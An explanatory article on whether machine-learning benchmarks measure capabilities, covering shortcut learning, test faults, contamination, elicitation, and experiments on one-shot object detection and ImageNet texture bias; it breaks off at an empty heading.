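# Do benchmarks measure capabilities, and does a mismatch between them explain why models fail?

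## Benchmarks, capabilities and the possible causes of a failure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare machine learning models. Benchmarks are usually named after an ability, such as object recognition or language understanding. A capability is what a model can reliably do across all the situations that the ability's name covers, when people prompt and equip it properly. A model's benchmark score may not accurately reflect its capability. For example, a model may classify nearly every photograph in a test set correctly but misread a street scene because it is raining.

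A common explanation for a model's failure is that it could pass the benchmark without having the ability being tested. On this account, the model learned a rule in training that was enough to pass, but the rule stopped working when conditions changed. The same failure could also occur because the test is wrong, the answers leaked into the training data, the prompt was poor, or the model lacks the ability in a way that a better benchmark would not have fixed. The cause matters because each one calls for a different fix.

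### How a benchmark works

Ranking programs on shared test data goes back to the 1980s. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had funded researchers who promised language translation and object recognition within a few years, and it needed a way to tell whether they were making progress. It adopted the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same narrow problem with the same public training data, and a referee scores the results on data the competitors have not seen.

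A modern benchmark still usually has a problem, a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a metric that turns answers into a number, and a public ranking. Some benchmarks have no training set, and developers train their models on other material. In MNIST, which dates from 1998, the problem is to identify the digit in a small grey image, and the metric is the share of correct answers. Current methods reach about 99.87%. Raji, Bender and colleagues add in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that a dataset with a metric becomes a benchmark when a community of researchers adopts it as a shared basis for comparing methods.

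Where there is a training set, it normally comes from the same source as the test set. The makers collect one pile of examples, shuffle it and put part of it aside. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Write f for the model, (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the n test items with their correct answers, and ℓ for the penalty that the metric assigns to an answer. The benchmark reports the average penalty,

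R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

while the quantity of interest is the expected penalty on fresh items from the same source,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

Freiesleben and Zezulka give the conditions under which the average is a good estimate of the expected value. The test data must be independent of the models, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

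If all of that holds, a score of 98% supports the claim that the model will get about 98% of further items from that source right, but not yet the claim that it recognises objects. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as M(F) ∧ A → I, where measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only together with extra assumptions A. For a claim about an ability, A has to include something like "these items represent the ability fairly", and more items from the same source cannot establish that. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test score reflects the ability that people take it to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the view that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test, so the same benchmark can support a modest claim but not an ambitious one.

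Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that no dataset can support claims as ambitious as general vision or general language understanding. Taken strictly, this argument would also invalidate every exam, since every exam tests only a sample. Their more damaging criticism is of how benchmark makers choose the sample. One would expect them to choose tasks for a test of general ability systematically, or from a theory of that ability, but Raji and colleagues found that the tasks looked more like whatever was easily available to the team.

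Desai (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measured different things, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a task structure or score format correlated more strongly than benchmarks that shared a named concept. The benchmarks may still measure different abilities, since abilities that improve together from one model generation to the next would also produce high correlations everywhere. Even so, a benchmark's label is weak evidence of what distinguishes its scores from those of other benchmarks. A review of 445 language model benchmarks, summarised in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), found that more than half used a contested definition of the concept they were meant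 to measure or did not define it at all.

### Stars, moons and the rules that tell them apart

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of why a model would learn something other than the ability. Any trained network implements a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to outputs, and the paper sorts the possible rules by how far each one generalizes.

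"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" uses a toy dataset of images, each of which shows a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. Most possible rules for telling them apart fail even on the training images. For example, "answer *star* whenever the image contains a white pixel" fails because moons have white pixels too. Other rules give the right answers on the training images but fail on new images of the same kind. These are overfitting solutions, and an extreme case would be a table that lists the training images with their labels. The ordinary held-out test set is meant to detect them.

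At least three rules remain that pass both the training set and the i.i.d. test. A model could classify the images by the shape of the object, by its location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three rules score well on the test because its images come from the same source as the training images and have the same regularities. In this taxonomy, a shortcut is a rule that scores well on the benchmark but fails where the intended ability would succeed. Separating the rules requires a shifted test, which is drawn from different conditions than the training data and chosen so that a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. Counting pixels fails when the objects vary in size, and using location fails when they move to other corners. Shape still works after both changes, and it is what people have in mind when they ask for a star.

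Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network of three fully connected layers on these images. It did very well on the i.i.d. test but no better than random guessing once they controlled for location. Nothing in the training data indicated that the network should classify by shape. The outcome also depended on the network's design. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image, so it could not have taken this shortcut.

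They also say that a good shifted test should use data that clearly differs from the training data, have a well-defined right answer (testing a photograph classifier on white noise has none), and be difficult for most current models. The last condition is sensible if the aim is to find weaknesses quickly, but tests that researchers picked because models fail on them cannot show how common such failures are.

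### The claim, and an example with numbers

Claudio Michaelis, who shared first authorship of the 2020 paper, made the general case in his Tübingen dissertation, *Why Machine Learning Models Fail* (2024). He finds that many failures in different areas of machine learning are explained by "models exploiting a mismatch between a benchmark and its associated capability". Exploiting such a mismatch makes models look better than they are. He also argues, from his experiments with detecting objects from a single example image, that people can mistake the limits of a benchmark for the limits of the models developed with it. A benchmark with narrow training data can then make a whole approach look worse than it is.

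A small mismatch on the test can become a large failure in use. In an invented example, a classifier has to say whether a photograph contains a cow. The intended rule is to check for the animal, which always gives the right answer. The shortcut is to check for grass. Since there are only two possible answers, the shortcut is wrong whenever it disagrees with the intended rule. This happens on only 2% of the test photographs, because the photographers mostly found their cows in fields and their other subjects elsewhere, but on 30% of the photographs in use.

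| Rule the model follows (illustrative figures) | Score on the test | Score in use |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (grass) | 98% | 70% |
| Intended rule (cow) | 100% | 100% |

In general, the shortcut scores 1 − d, where d is the share of items on which the rules disagree, and d depends on the photographs as much as on the model. A bigger test from the same source would only measure the 98% more precisely. The 98% is also not enough to identify which rule the model uses, because a model that looks for the cow and errs at random on one photograph in fifty would score 98% too, both on the test and in use. On a shifted test containing only photographs on which the rules disagree, the grass rule would score 0% and the cow rule, with its random errors, about 98%.

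The example also suggests why training can stop at the shortcut. If the training photographs resemble the test photographs, only 2% of them still push a model towards a better rule once it has learned to look for grass. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual loss function for classification, the quantity that training tries to reduce, encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. Adding more photographs doesn't change this unless they change d. If d is zero on both the training and the test data, neither dataset provides evidence for one rule over the other, which researchers call underspecification.

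### Other causes of the same failure

A drop from 98% to 70% does not by itself show that a model followed a shortcut or, if it did, where the fault lay. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates two ways a benchmark can go wrong. In a training-side fault, the training data let the model learn a shortcut. In a test-side fault, the test result is wrong because the test rewards a shortcut, contains errors or rejects correct answers. A dataset split at random tends to have both faults. In the toy example above, the model learned the location rule from the placement of the stars in the training images, and the test didn't reveal this because its images had the same placement.

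One can test whether the training data caused the failure by changing only those data. If the same kind of network passes the shifted test after training on stars and moons in random positions, the old training data caused the failure. If it still fails, the mismatch does not fully explain the failure.

The test needs a different check, called a partial-input baseline, in which experimenters remove a supposedly essential part of the input and see how much a model can still score. Brown and colleagues, who work on benchmarks for models that take both images and text, give the example of a question that asks how tall the refrigerator in a picture is. Most refrigerators are between 150 and 180 cm tall, so a model can answer quite well without the picture. A high score without the image shows that the test does not require the ability it is named for. It does not show that a model with access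 to the image ignored it, and Brown and colleagues add that it does not explain why particular questions are open to guessing. A low score does not rule out a shortcut either, because the shortcut may be in the part that was removed. Removing the photograph from the cow test, for example, would also remove the grass, so a model that relies on the grass would still score low.

A fault in the test can also make a model seem to fail when it hasn't. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, cites the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which seemed to get worse at a coding task between two updates. The model had begun to format its code slightly differently, and the automatic check could not process the new format. In a case like that, someone who reads the rejected answers will find correct ones among them.

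Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It inflates the benchmark score, so weaker performance later looks like a collapse, even though the ability was never as high as the score suggested. Harding and Sharadin mention that GPT-4 had largely memorised a set of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers had used to study causal reasoning. A sign of contamination is a higher score on old items than on newly written ones of the same kind and difficulty. Contamination is not sharply distinct from shortcut learning. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Melanie Mitchell includes what she calls approximate retrieval among the reasons to distrust high scores. A model may rely on its memory of similar material without having seen the exact question.

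A model can also fail because of poor elicitation. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, time and software that people use to bring out what a model can do. It includes the harness, the software that presents the tasks, manages the model's memory and tools, and collects its answers. If the same model succeeds after a change of prompt or harness, with no further training, poor elicitation probably caused the earlier failure. This inference is weaker if the new prompt contains part of the solution, because that also raises scores.

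The remaining possibility is that the model lacks the capability. In a sense this is already true of the network that sorts stars by location, since it has no grasp of shape. But to rival the mismatch explanation, the hypothesis must be that this kind of model would have failed even if the training data and test had required the ability. The evidence for this is mostly that the failure persists after other causes are ruled out, on fresh items with corrected marking, under varied prompts, and after training in which the known shortcuts no longer work. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the same problem in the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict events in young people's lives. Every entry did poorly, and some researchers wondered whether such events are unpredictable in principle. To conclude that, they would have needed to rule out that the sample was too small or that the data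 lacked important predictors.

### What it means to have a capability

The contrast between poor elicitation and a missing ability is older than machine learning. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a creature knows, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. In 2020 the psychologist Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that comparisons between people and machines had neglected this distinction. Infants drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. Yet in a puppet show they stare longer at an object that floats in the air than at one that rests on a surface, so they may know that things fall but lack the motor control to act on it.

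Removing the obstacle can also confirm that the capability is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but this might be only because of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone argues that one cannot tell beforehand whether such an experiment will reveal a capability or confirm its absence.

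Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to define capability. Roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put the verb in inverted commas to avoid assuming that models have intentions. A model counts as trying to do X when doing X is the best explanation of its output. To test this, they propose checking whether the output changes when, and only when, the input changes in a way that matters to X. If a model is trying to add when it answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", it should give a different answer when 24 replaces 23, but still answer 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model whose prompt began with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question would also answer correctly, but it would fail the test because its answer would stay the same when the numbers changed.

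The definition therefore excludes success by coincidence. Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who has to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He might get every vase right because he has already seen them all with their labels, or because he sorts them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. In either case, his perfect record is poor evidence that he can detect forgeries. For models, Harding and Sharadin suggest asking many questions under several sets of conditions, discarding the outputs that do not count as attempts, and checking whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest. Refusals and misunderstandings then do not count against the model. The method could also excuse too many failures if evaluators discard nearly everything, and they warn against claims about an ability when a model "tries" only on a narrow range of questions.

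### Is the explanation circular?

The idea of a shortcut is open to a serious objection. Geirhos and colleagues themselves write that which rule is the intended one is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". And if a shortcut is any rule that does well on the benchmark and badly elsewhere, then every model that does well on the benchmark and badly elsewhere has followed a shortcut by definition. Saying that it failed *because* of the shortcut then adds nothing, since the same could be said after any failure and no observation could count against it.

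The literature has no agreed definition of a shortcut that would rule this out. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds no unified formal definition. It describes three lines of work, which define a shortcut by how it generalises, by the lack of a causal link between feature and label, or by its brittleness under adversarial changes to the input. These definitions need not cover the same features. The typical height of a refrigerator is sound knowledge that holds in most kitchens, but Brown and colleagues count it as a shortcut because they define shortcuts by their effect on the task, not by their origin. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticises the mostly informal use of these terms and rejects a definition of "spurious" that requires the feature to be unpredictive. A spurious feature can predict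 the label perfectly, as location did for the stars and moons.

The best reply is to give up the general statement and defend particular ones. Even if "the network follows a shortcut" is empty, "the network goes by location" implies that the network will label a star in a moon's corner as a moon, and that replacing a star with a moon in the same corner will leave the answer unchanged. A network that had merely learned shape badly would make errors in all the corners, and it should still beat chance on a test with every corner swapped, whereas a network that goes by location should get nearly everything wrong. So researchers have to name the suspected rule before they look at the results, and then intervene on the feature it depends on. Harding and Sharadin similarly say that evaluators must find changes to the input for which the two candidate activities would produce different outputs, and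 should register their test in advance.

Geirhos and colleagues recount a story from animal research in which an intervention showed how rats were solving a task. The rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was odd because rats have poor colour vision. They were in fact smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer find their way. The story rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s, which its source confirmed by email in 2019, but its logic is sound. Smell was a definite hypothesis, and the experiment would have counted against it if the rats had still found their way.

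This reply has limits. If the location hypothesis fails, someone can propose size, and then some pattern in the pixels that people cannot see. Each proposal is testable, but a researcher who tries twenty and reports only the one that worked has not tested much, so the failed guesses must also be reported. Harding and Sharadin concede that no behavioural test can separate two rules that agree on every input, and that it is often unclear how much one must reword a question before the model can no longer rely on memory. They expect some cases will require looking inside the model.

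Someone still has to decide what the intended rule is, and people tend to choose the one they would use themselves. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows in a case study how human bias can affect the interpretation of results about machines. This bias can lead people to judge machines too generously or too harshly. Geirhos and colleagues worry about excessive generosity, and adapt Morgan's Canon, a maxim from animal psychology, to say that a result should never be attributed to a high-level ability if a shortcut can adequately explain it. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner worries that machines are judged too harshly, and uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of what humans do.

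It helps to define "intended" by the situations in which people will use the model and the answers that count as correct there, without specifying how the model reaches them. A rule that differs from the human one but gives the right answers in all those situations is not a shortcut. The verdict therefore depends on how the model is used, which Harding and Sharadin accept. If Kevin works for an auctioneer who only shows him vases he has memorised, he can detect forgeries in that job, though he lacks the general ability and would be of little use at another auction house.

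## One-shot object detection and the breadth of the training data

*Why Machine Learning Models Fail* argues that people can mistake the limits of a benchmark for the limits of a model, and it bases this argument on experiments with one-shot object detection. In this task, a model receives a photograph of a scene and one example image of an object, such as a casserole dish, and has to draw a box around every object of that kind in the scene. An ordinary detector works from a fixed list of categories, and adding a category means labelling many more pictures and retraining it. A one-shot detector should find objects from a category that nobody labelled for it.

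### How the detector works and how researchers score it

The detectors in these experiments are Siamese networks, in which the example and the scene pass through the same feature extractor, the backbone. The backbone describes each position in the scene by a vector of features, s(x, y). It processes the example in the same way, and the detector averages the result into a single vector, e. At every position it then computes the difference

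d(x, y) = |s(x, y) − e|,

feature by feature. Small differences indicate a part of the scene that resembles the example. The later stages of the network receive d together with s. They propose boxes that might contain an object, classify each box as a match or not, and adjust its edges. None of this depends on a list of categories, so the detector can take an example of anything without retraining. But because the later stages also receive s, they could learn to recognise familiar objects directly instead of by comparison.

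To test the detector on new categories, researchers delete the labels for every fourth category in a dataset before training. They do this four times, holding out a different quarter each time, so every category is new to one of the four detectors. For each training photograph, they pick a category that appears in it, take an example of that category from another photograph, and treat everything else as background. Held-out objects still appear in the training photographs, but they always count as background because they have no labels.

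The score, AP50, is average precision at 50% overlap. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The detector also gives each box a confidence, and the evaluation goes through the boxes from most to least confident. At each step, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and AP50 is its mean across categories, with 100 as a perfect score. A detector that draws a box around every object will find most of its targets, but its precision will depend on how many other objects are in the picture.

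### Early failures and the case against the models

Michaelis, Bethge and Ecker (2018) began with an artificial version of the problem in *One-Shot Segmentation in Clutter*. They piled up between 4 and 256 handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection that covers many alphabets, in random colours, sizes and orientations. The model had to find one target character, which always lay fully visible on top, and mark its pixels. On characters from alphabets it had not trained on, the overlap between the marked pixels and the true ones fell from 97.1% in scenes of 4 characters to 38.4% in scenes of 256. The novelty of these characters had little effect, since the model did only about 3% worse on them than on characters it had trained with.

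A crowded scene also offers more candidates to choose from, which could explain the drop. To check this, Michaelis and colleagues gave a similar network the location of every character. When they also cut each character out of its surroundings, the network still picked the right one from among 256 characters 96.2% of the time. When they left the surroundings in, it located the target only 41.3% of the time. They concluded that clutter was a serious problem for the convolutional networks of the day.

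In *One-Shot Instance Segmentation*, Michaelis, Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues (2018) moved on to COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with 80 labelled categories. Their detector scored 37.6 on the categories it had trained on and 16.3 on new ones, while randomly placed boxes scored 1.2. The detector usually drew its boxes well, but often around the wrong object. When it searched for a new category, it frequently returned objects from the training categories, especially people, cars, airplanes and clocks. It also did worse in crowded photographs. Michaelis and colleagues concluded that their model's main difficulty was picking out objects of the right category, and that future models would have to handle cluttered scenes better.

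Neither experiment varied the number of training categories, so neither could show whether the training data were at fault. The Omniglot model trained on 964 characters, with ten drawings of each, and generalised well to new characters, while each COCO detector trained on 60 categories and did not generalise well to new ones. In retrospect, this difference was a hint that the detectors had trained on too few categories, but only a hint, because photographs of objects also vary far more than handwritten characters.

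### A black image in place of the example

Michaelis, Bethge and Ecker (2022) tested this hypothesis with a stronger version of the detector in *A Broad Dataset is All You Need for One-Shot Object Detection*, a revision of a 2020 paper. They first checked whether the existing tests required the ability at all by replacing the example with an all-black image, which contains no information about what to look for. They ran this partial-input baseline on COCO and on Pascal VOC, an older dataset with 20 categories.

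| AP50 | Pascal VOC, training categories | Pascal VOC, held-out categories | COCO, training categories | COCO, held-out categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real example | 82.7 | 37.6 | 49.7 | 22.8 |
| Black image | 59.6 | 33.2 | 10.1 | 4.4 |

The detector kept 88% of its score on the held-out categories of Pascal VOC when it was given no example. The average Pascal VOC photograph contains 2.9 objects from 1.6 categories, and the test only covers categories that are present in the photograph, so a detector that boxes everything will usually be right. COCO photographs contain an average of 7.3 objects from 2.9 categories, and the same strategy fails on them. This is a fault in the Pascal VOC test. Some newer detectors had reportedly closed the gap between training and held-out categories on Pascal VOC, but that is weak evidence that they could recognise a new object from an example.

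The black-image scores also provide evidence about the cause of the gap. On Pascal VOC, the detector scored 26 points higher on training categories than on held-out ones even when a black image replaced the example. Each of the 20 categories was a training category for some of the four detectors and held out for others, so the held-out ones were not simply harder. Poor comparison between example and scene cannot explain the difference either, because the black image gave the detector nothing to compare. The detector was more likely to box the kinds of object it had been trained to box, perhaps partly because training had treated the others as background.

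In *WALDO*, Gupta, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran a related check on detectors that find one specific object, such as a particular mug, from a single example photograph. They replaced the example with a picture of a different object but still scored the answers against the original. On a benchmark of household scenes, the share of correct first answers fell from 44.6% to 5.4%, so the detector was clearly using the example. On a second benchmark, of cars and aircraft, the swap made no significant difference to any of their detectors, which were evidently matching the category and not the individual object. They had also found a shortcut in their training data, where the number of objects in an image helped to predict whether the target was present, and changed how they generated the images.

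### More categories, smaller gap

On COCO the detector did need the example, but it scored 26.9 points lower on held-out categories than on training categories. Michaelis and colleagues suspected that it was memorising the training categories because there were only 60. They trained the same detector on Objects365, which has 365 categories, and LVIS, which has 1,203, again holding out a quarter of the categories. Relative performance in the table is the score on held-out categories divided by the score on training categories.

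| Dataset | Categories used in training | AP50, training categories | AP50, held-out categories | Gap | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 60 | 49.7 | 22.8 | 26.9 | 46% |
| Objects365 | 274 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 4.6 | 76% |
| LVIS | 902 | 31.5 | 28.0 | 3.5 | 89% |

These datasets differ in much more than their number of categories, so the table alone does not establish the cause. Michaelis and colleagues therefore varied the number of training categories within each of the two larger datasets. With fewer than 100, a clear gap appeared on both. The held-out score rose as they added categories.

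More categories also bring more labelled objects, which might have caused the improvement. In the control experiment, one detector trained on all the labelled objects in 10% of the LVIS categories, about 90, and another trained on the same number of objects drawn evenly from all 900 or so. The second detector did better on held-out categories, and the same was true for every other fraction tested. Adding more examples per category brought diminishing returns, but the benefit of adding categories had not levelled off by the time all the available LVIS categories were in use.

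This control does not rule out that the objects in the broader set came from a greater variety of photographs. In *Few-Shot Object Detection with Attention-RPN and Multi-Relation Detector*, Fan, Zhuo and colleagues (2019) varied the number of training categories while keeping the number of photographs roughly constant, at 26,000 to 27,000. With five examples of each new category, AP50 on those categories rose from 60.3 after training on 300 categories to 62.7 with 500 and 64.7 with 800. Training on COCO, which has 80 categories and 115,000 photographs, gave only 49.1, but COCO also differs in other ways from the dataset the test images came from.

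Fan and colleagues achieved a larger gain without new data. They first trained their detector with only an example of the right category. When they added an example of a wrong category, whose objects the detector had to reject, AP50 rose from 55.0 to 63.8. If every training example has a match in the picture, a detector can succeed by boxing whatever stands out. So the training procedure, as well as the dataset, determines whether the detector has to learn to compare the example with the picture.

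The number of training categories also affected how much a larger backbone appeared to help. When Michaelis and colleagues switched to one, the score on COCO rose by 6.7 points for training categories but only 0.7 for held-out ones. On LVIS, the gains were 3.9 and 3.3 points. Training three times longer lowered the held-out score by 0.9 points on COCO but raised it by 0.7 on LVIS. A researcher who used only COCO could have concluded that larger backbones barely help one-shot detection, when the obstacle was the training data. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a narrow benchmark can make a good approach look bad.

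### Lower scores on familiar categories

The gap between training and held-out categories was smaller on LVIS than on COCO mostly because the training score was lower. It fell from 49.7 on COCO to 31.5 on LVIS, while the held-out score rose from 22.8 to 28.0. On Objects365, relative performance was far higher than on COCO, but the held-out score was lower, at 14.8. A detector that scored equally badly on training and held-out categories would have a relative performance of 100%. The raw scores are not directly comparable either, because each dataset has its own test photographs and categories.

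One of the experiments avoids most of these problems. LVIS relabels COCO's photographs, so Michaelis and colleagues could train on the LVIS labels, leave out everything that corresponded to a held-out COCO category, and test on COCO. The score on held-out categories rose from 22.8 to 25.0, while the score on training categories fell from 49.7 to 36.2. The gap shrank by 15.7 points, of which 13.5 came from doing worse on the training categories and 2.2 from doing better on the held-out ones. Relative performance rose from 46% to 69%, which makes the result look much better than the 2.2-point gain does.

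The score on familiar categories dropped, as one would expect if the detector had previously memorised them and could no longer do so. But LVIS also has only about 1,100 labelled objects per category on average, compared with nearly 11,000 in COCO, and its annotators did not mark every object. Fewer and less complete labels could lower the score even if the detector's strategy did not change. The experiment within LVIS is more favourable to the hypothesis, since the training score stayed flat as the held-out score rose, whereas within Objects365 the training score fell.

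Switching from COCO to LVIS labels raised the held-out score on COCO by more with the larger backbone, from 23.5 to 27.4. Changing the model could also help. A transformer-based detector trained only on COCO had reached 24.3 with the smaller backbone, close to the Siamese detector's 25.0 with broader labels. The broader data improved generalisation, but the absolute gain on COCO was modest, and Michaelis and colleagues say that one-shot detection is not solved.

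### Narrow data or memorised categories?

"The benchmark was too narrow" and "the model memorised categories" are mostly parts of the same explanation, although the first seems to blame the data and the second the model. With 60 categories, a detector can do well in training by learning what each one looks like, as this one did. With 902, that is harder, and a general way of comparing objects is more useful.

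Narrow data could also cause a gap without any memorising. A detector trained on 60 categories may never have needed to learn the features that distinguish, for example, one kitchen utensil from another. Both explanations predict that the gap will shrink as categories are added. The memorising explanation more specifically predicts that the detector will mistake familiar objects for new ones, and that extra capacity will mainly benefit the training categories. Both of these results occurred on COCO, which favours the memorising explanation, although people and cars are so common in photographs that any detector would have many chances to box them by mistake.

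The two benchmarks also had different faults. Pascal VOC's test barely required the example. COCO's held-out test did require it and exposed the failure, so the suspected fault there is in the training labels. Changing only those labels improved the result, as expected if they were at fault. But the improved score of 25.0 is still only about half of what the same detector scored on COCO categories familiar from training, so narrow training data had not been shown to explain the whole failure.

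It is also unclear why the number of categories matters. Michaelis and colleagues ask whether the cause is the number itself, or the diversity of the categories, how finely they are divided, how often they occur, or how closely the new ones are related to the old. *What leads to generalization of object proposals?* (Wang et al., 2020) separates visual diversity from the fineness of the labels. Splitting "dog" into breeds, for example, makes the labels finer without adding visual variety. A dataset with 902 training categories is also more likely to include a close relative of any category held out from it, so its held-out categories are less novel than COCO's. This is no drawback for a household robot, but it weakens Michaelis and colleagues' hope that continuing the trend would lead to a detector for any object.

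### Example-based detection in 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors train on far more than 1,203 categories. Many are open-vocabulary, meaning they accept the name of any category as text, and several also accept examples. SAM 3, a model from Meta, takes a short phrase, an example or both, and outlines every matching object. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (*SAM 3*, 2025) trained it on data with 4 million distinct phrases. It scored 48.8 on LVIS without training on that dataset, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system. This measure is stricter than AP50 and is based on outlines, so the score cannot be compared with the Siamese detector's 28.0. The result is also not a test of new categories in the earlier sense, because few LVIS categories can have been new to a model trained on 4 million phrases.

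As well as being broad, SAM 3's training data included many "hard negatives", phrases for things that are absent from the picture but that the model is likely to detect anyway. The model also has a separate output for whether the requested thing is present. Carion and colleagues report that the hard negatives, this output and the choice of backbone each improved the results. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) similarly argues that detectors given only positive examples are easily misled by lookalikes.

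Some tests now use easier examples. *OPUS* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a detector that accepts text and examples. When the example is an object in the test photograph itself, the detector scores 68.1 on COCO and 69.2 on a subset of LVIS, again on a stricter measure than AP50. With 16 examples per category from other photographs, which is closer to the original task, it scores 43.4 and 38.6. Wei and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to their training, which used only examples from the same photograph. One change to the model raised the same-photograph score on LVIS from 57.5 to 63.0 but lowered the other score from 35.3 to 33.3, a drop that the easier test alone would have missed. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) also takes its examples from the test photograph.

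Wei and colleagues also provide a newer test of broad training data. They rebuilt an earlier detector, T-Rex2, and trained it on successively larger collections, up to about 8 million images. On LVIS, its score rose from 33.6 to 40.5 when prompted with examples from other photographs, and from 26.5 to 45.2 when prompted with text. On COCO, the same scores changed little, from 41.3 to 41.4 and from 45.8 to 47.1. The smallest collection already included Objects365, which probably left little room for improvement on COCO's everyday categories but more on many of the rarer categories in LVIS. The collections grew in images as well as categories, so this experiment, unlike the 2022 control, does not isolate the effect of breadth.

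Breadth has thus been very important for rare categories, but the model's design still matters. When Wei and colleagues trained their own detector on the same collections and with the same type of backbone as T-Rex2, its LVIS score with same-photograph examples rose by 6.5 points, compared with 3.1 for T-Rex2. The features that a detector starts from had an even clearer effect when Gupta and colleagues trained the same small detection network on top of several frozen backbones, using the same 70 objects each time. Depending on the backbone, the share of correct first answers was 6 to about 28 percentage points lower on new objects than when those objects had been included in training.

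The detectors also still have trouble recognising that an object is absent. In the 2018 COCO experiment, every photograph was guaranteed to contain the requested category. This was meant as a temporary simplification, but *Indirect Attention* (2025) still defines the task that way. Gupta and colleagues dropped the guarantee and had detectors look for every test object in every scene. At a presence threshold of 50%, their best detector reported the object as present in 1,194 of the 2,496 cases where it was absent.

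## ImageNet, new test images and the dispute over texture

The one-shot detectors had too few categories to learn from, but ImageNet, the benchmark behind much of the progress in image classification during the 2010s, has 1,000 categories and more than a million training photographs. A model has to name the object in each photograph, and its score is the share it gets right, either with its first guess (top-1) or with any of its five best (top-5). Researchers took this score as a measure of object recognition. Many also assumed that the networks recognised objects largely by shape, combining edges into parts such as wheels, and parts into whole objects such as cars.

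A model can do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of an object's parts. A BagNet is a network that cannot use this arrangement, because it looks at an image only through small square windows and adds up the evidence from each. On images 224 pixels wide, a BagNet has a top-5 score of 86.4% with windows 33 pixels wide and 70.0% with windows 9 pixels wide. ResNet-50, a standard network with the same basic design but no such restriction, scores 92.9%. Local evidence is therefore enough for most of the score, but these results do not show that ordinary networks rely on it.

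### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether ordinary networks rely on shape or texture by making pictures in which the two indicate different categories. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, from 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. They used only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. A style-transfer program, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another, then combined these into 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

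People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right answer. The networks classified the same images. For both, the measure was

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

This leaves out answers that matched neither cue, which were common for people and networks alike. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

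The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and outline drawings. But networks generally perform poorly on images unlike those they were trained on, so this result could have had little to do with texture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore designed the cue-conflict images to look more like natural photographs.

They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. When the same network, ResNet-50, was trained on these images, it had a shape bias of 81%. The network could therefore learn to use shape, but the ordinary training photographs had not required it to. Repainting also removed most of what the BagNets relied on. The one with 9-pixel windows fell from 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet to 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version.

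Texture is still useful for classifying ordinary photographs. The network trained only on repainted images had a top-5 score of 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet, about ten points below the usual network. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on both kinds of image and then on ordinary ones alone, the top-1 score rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.7%. Using that network as the basis of an object detector also raised the detector's score on Pascal VOC from 70.7 to 75.1. Training on repainted images alone made the network more robust to almost every distortion they tried, but not to blurring.

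### Texture or local shape?

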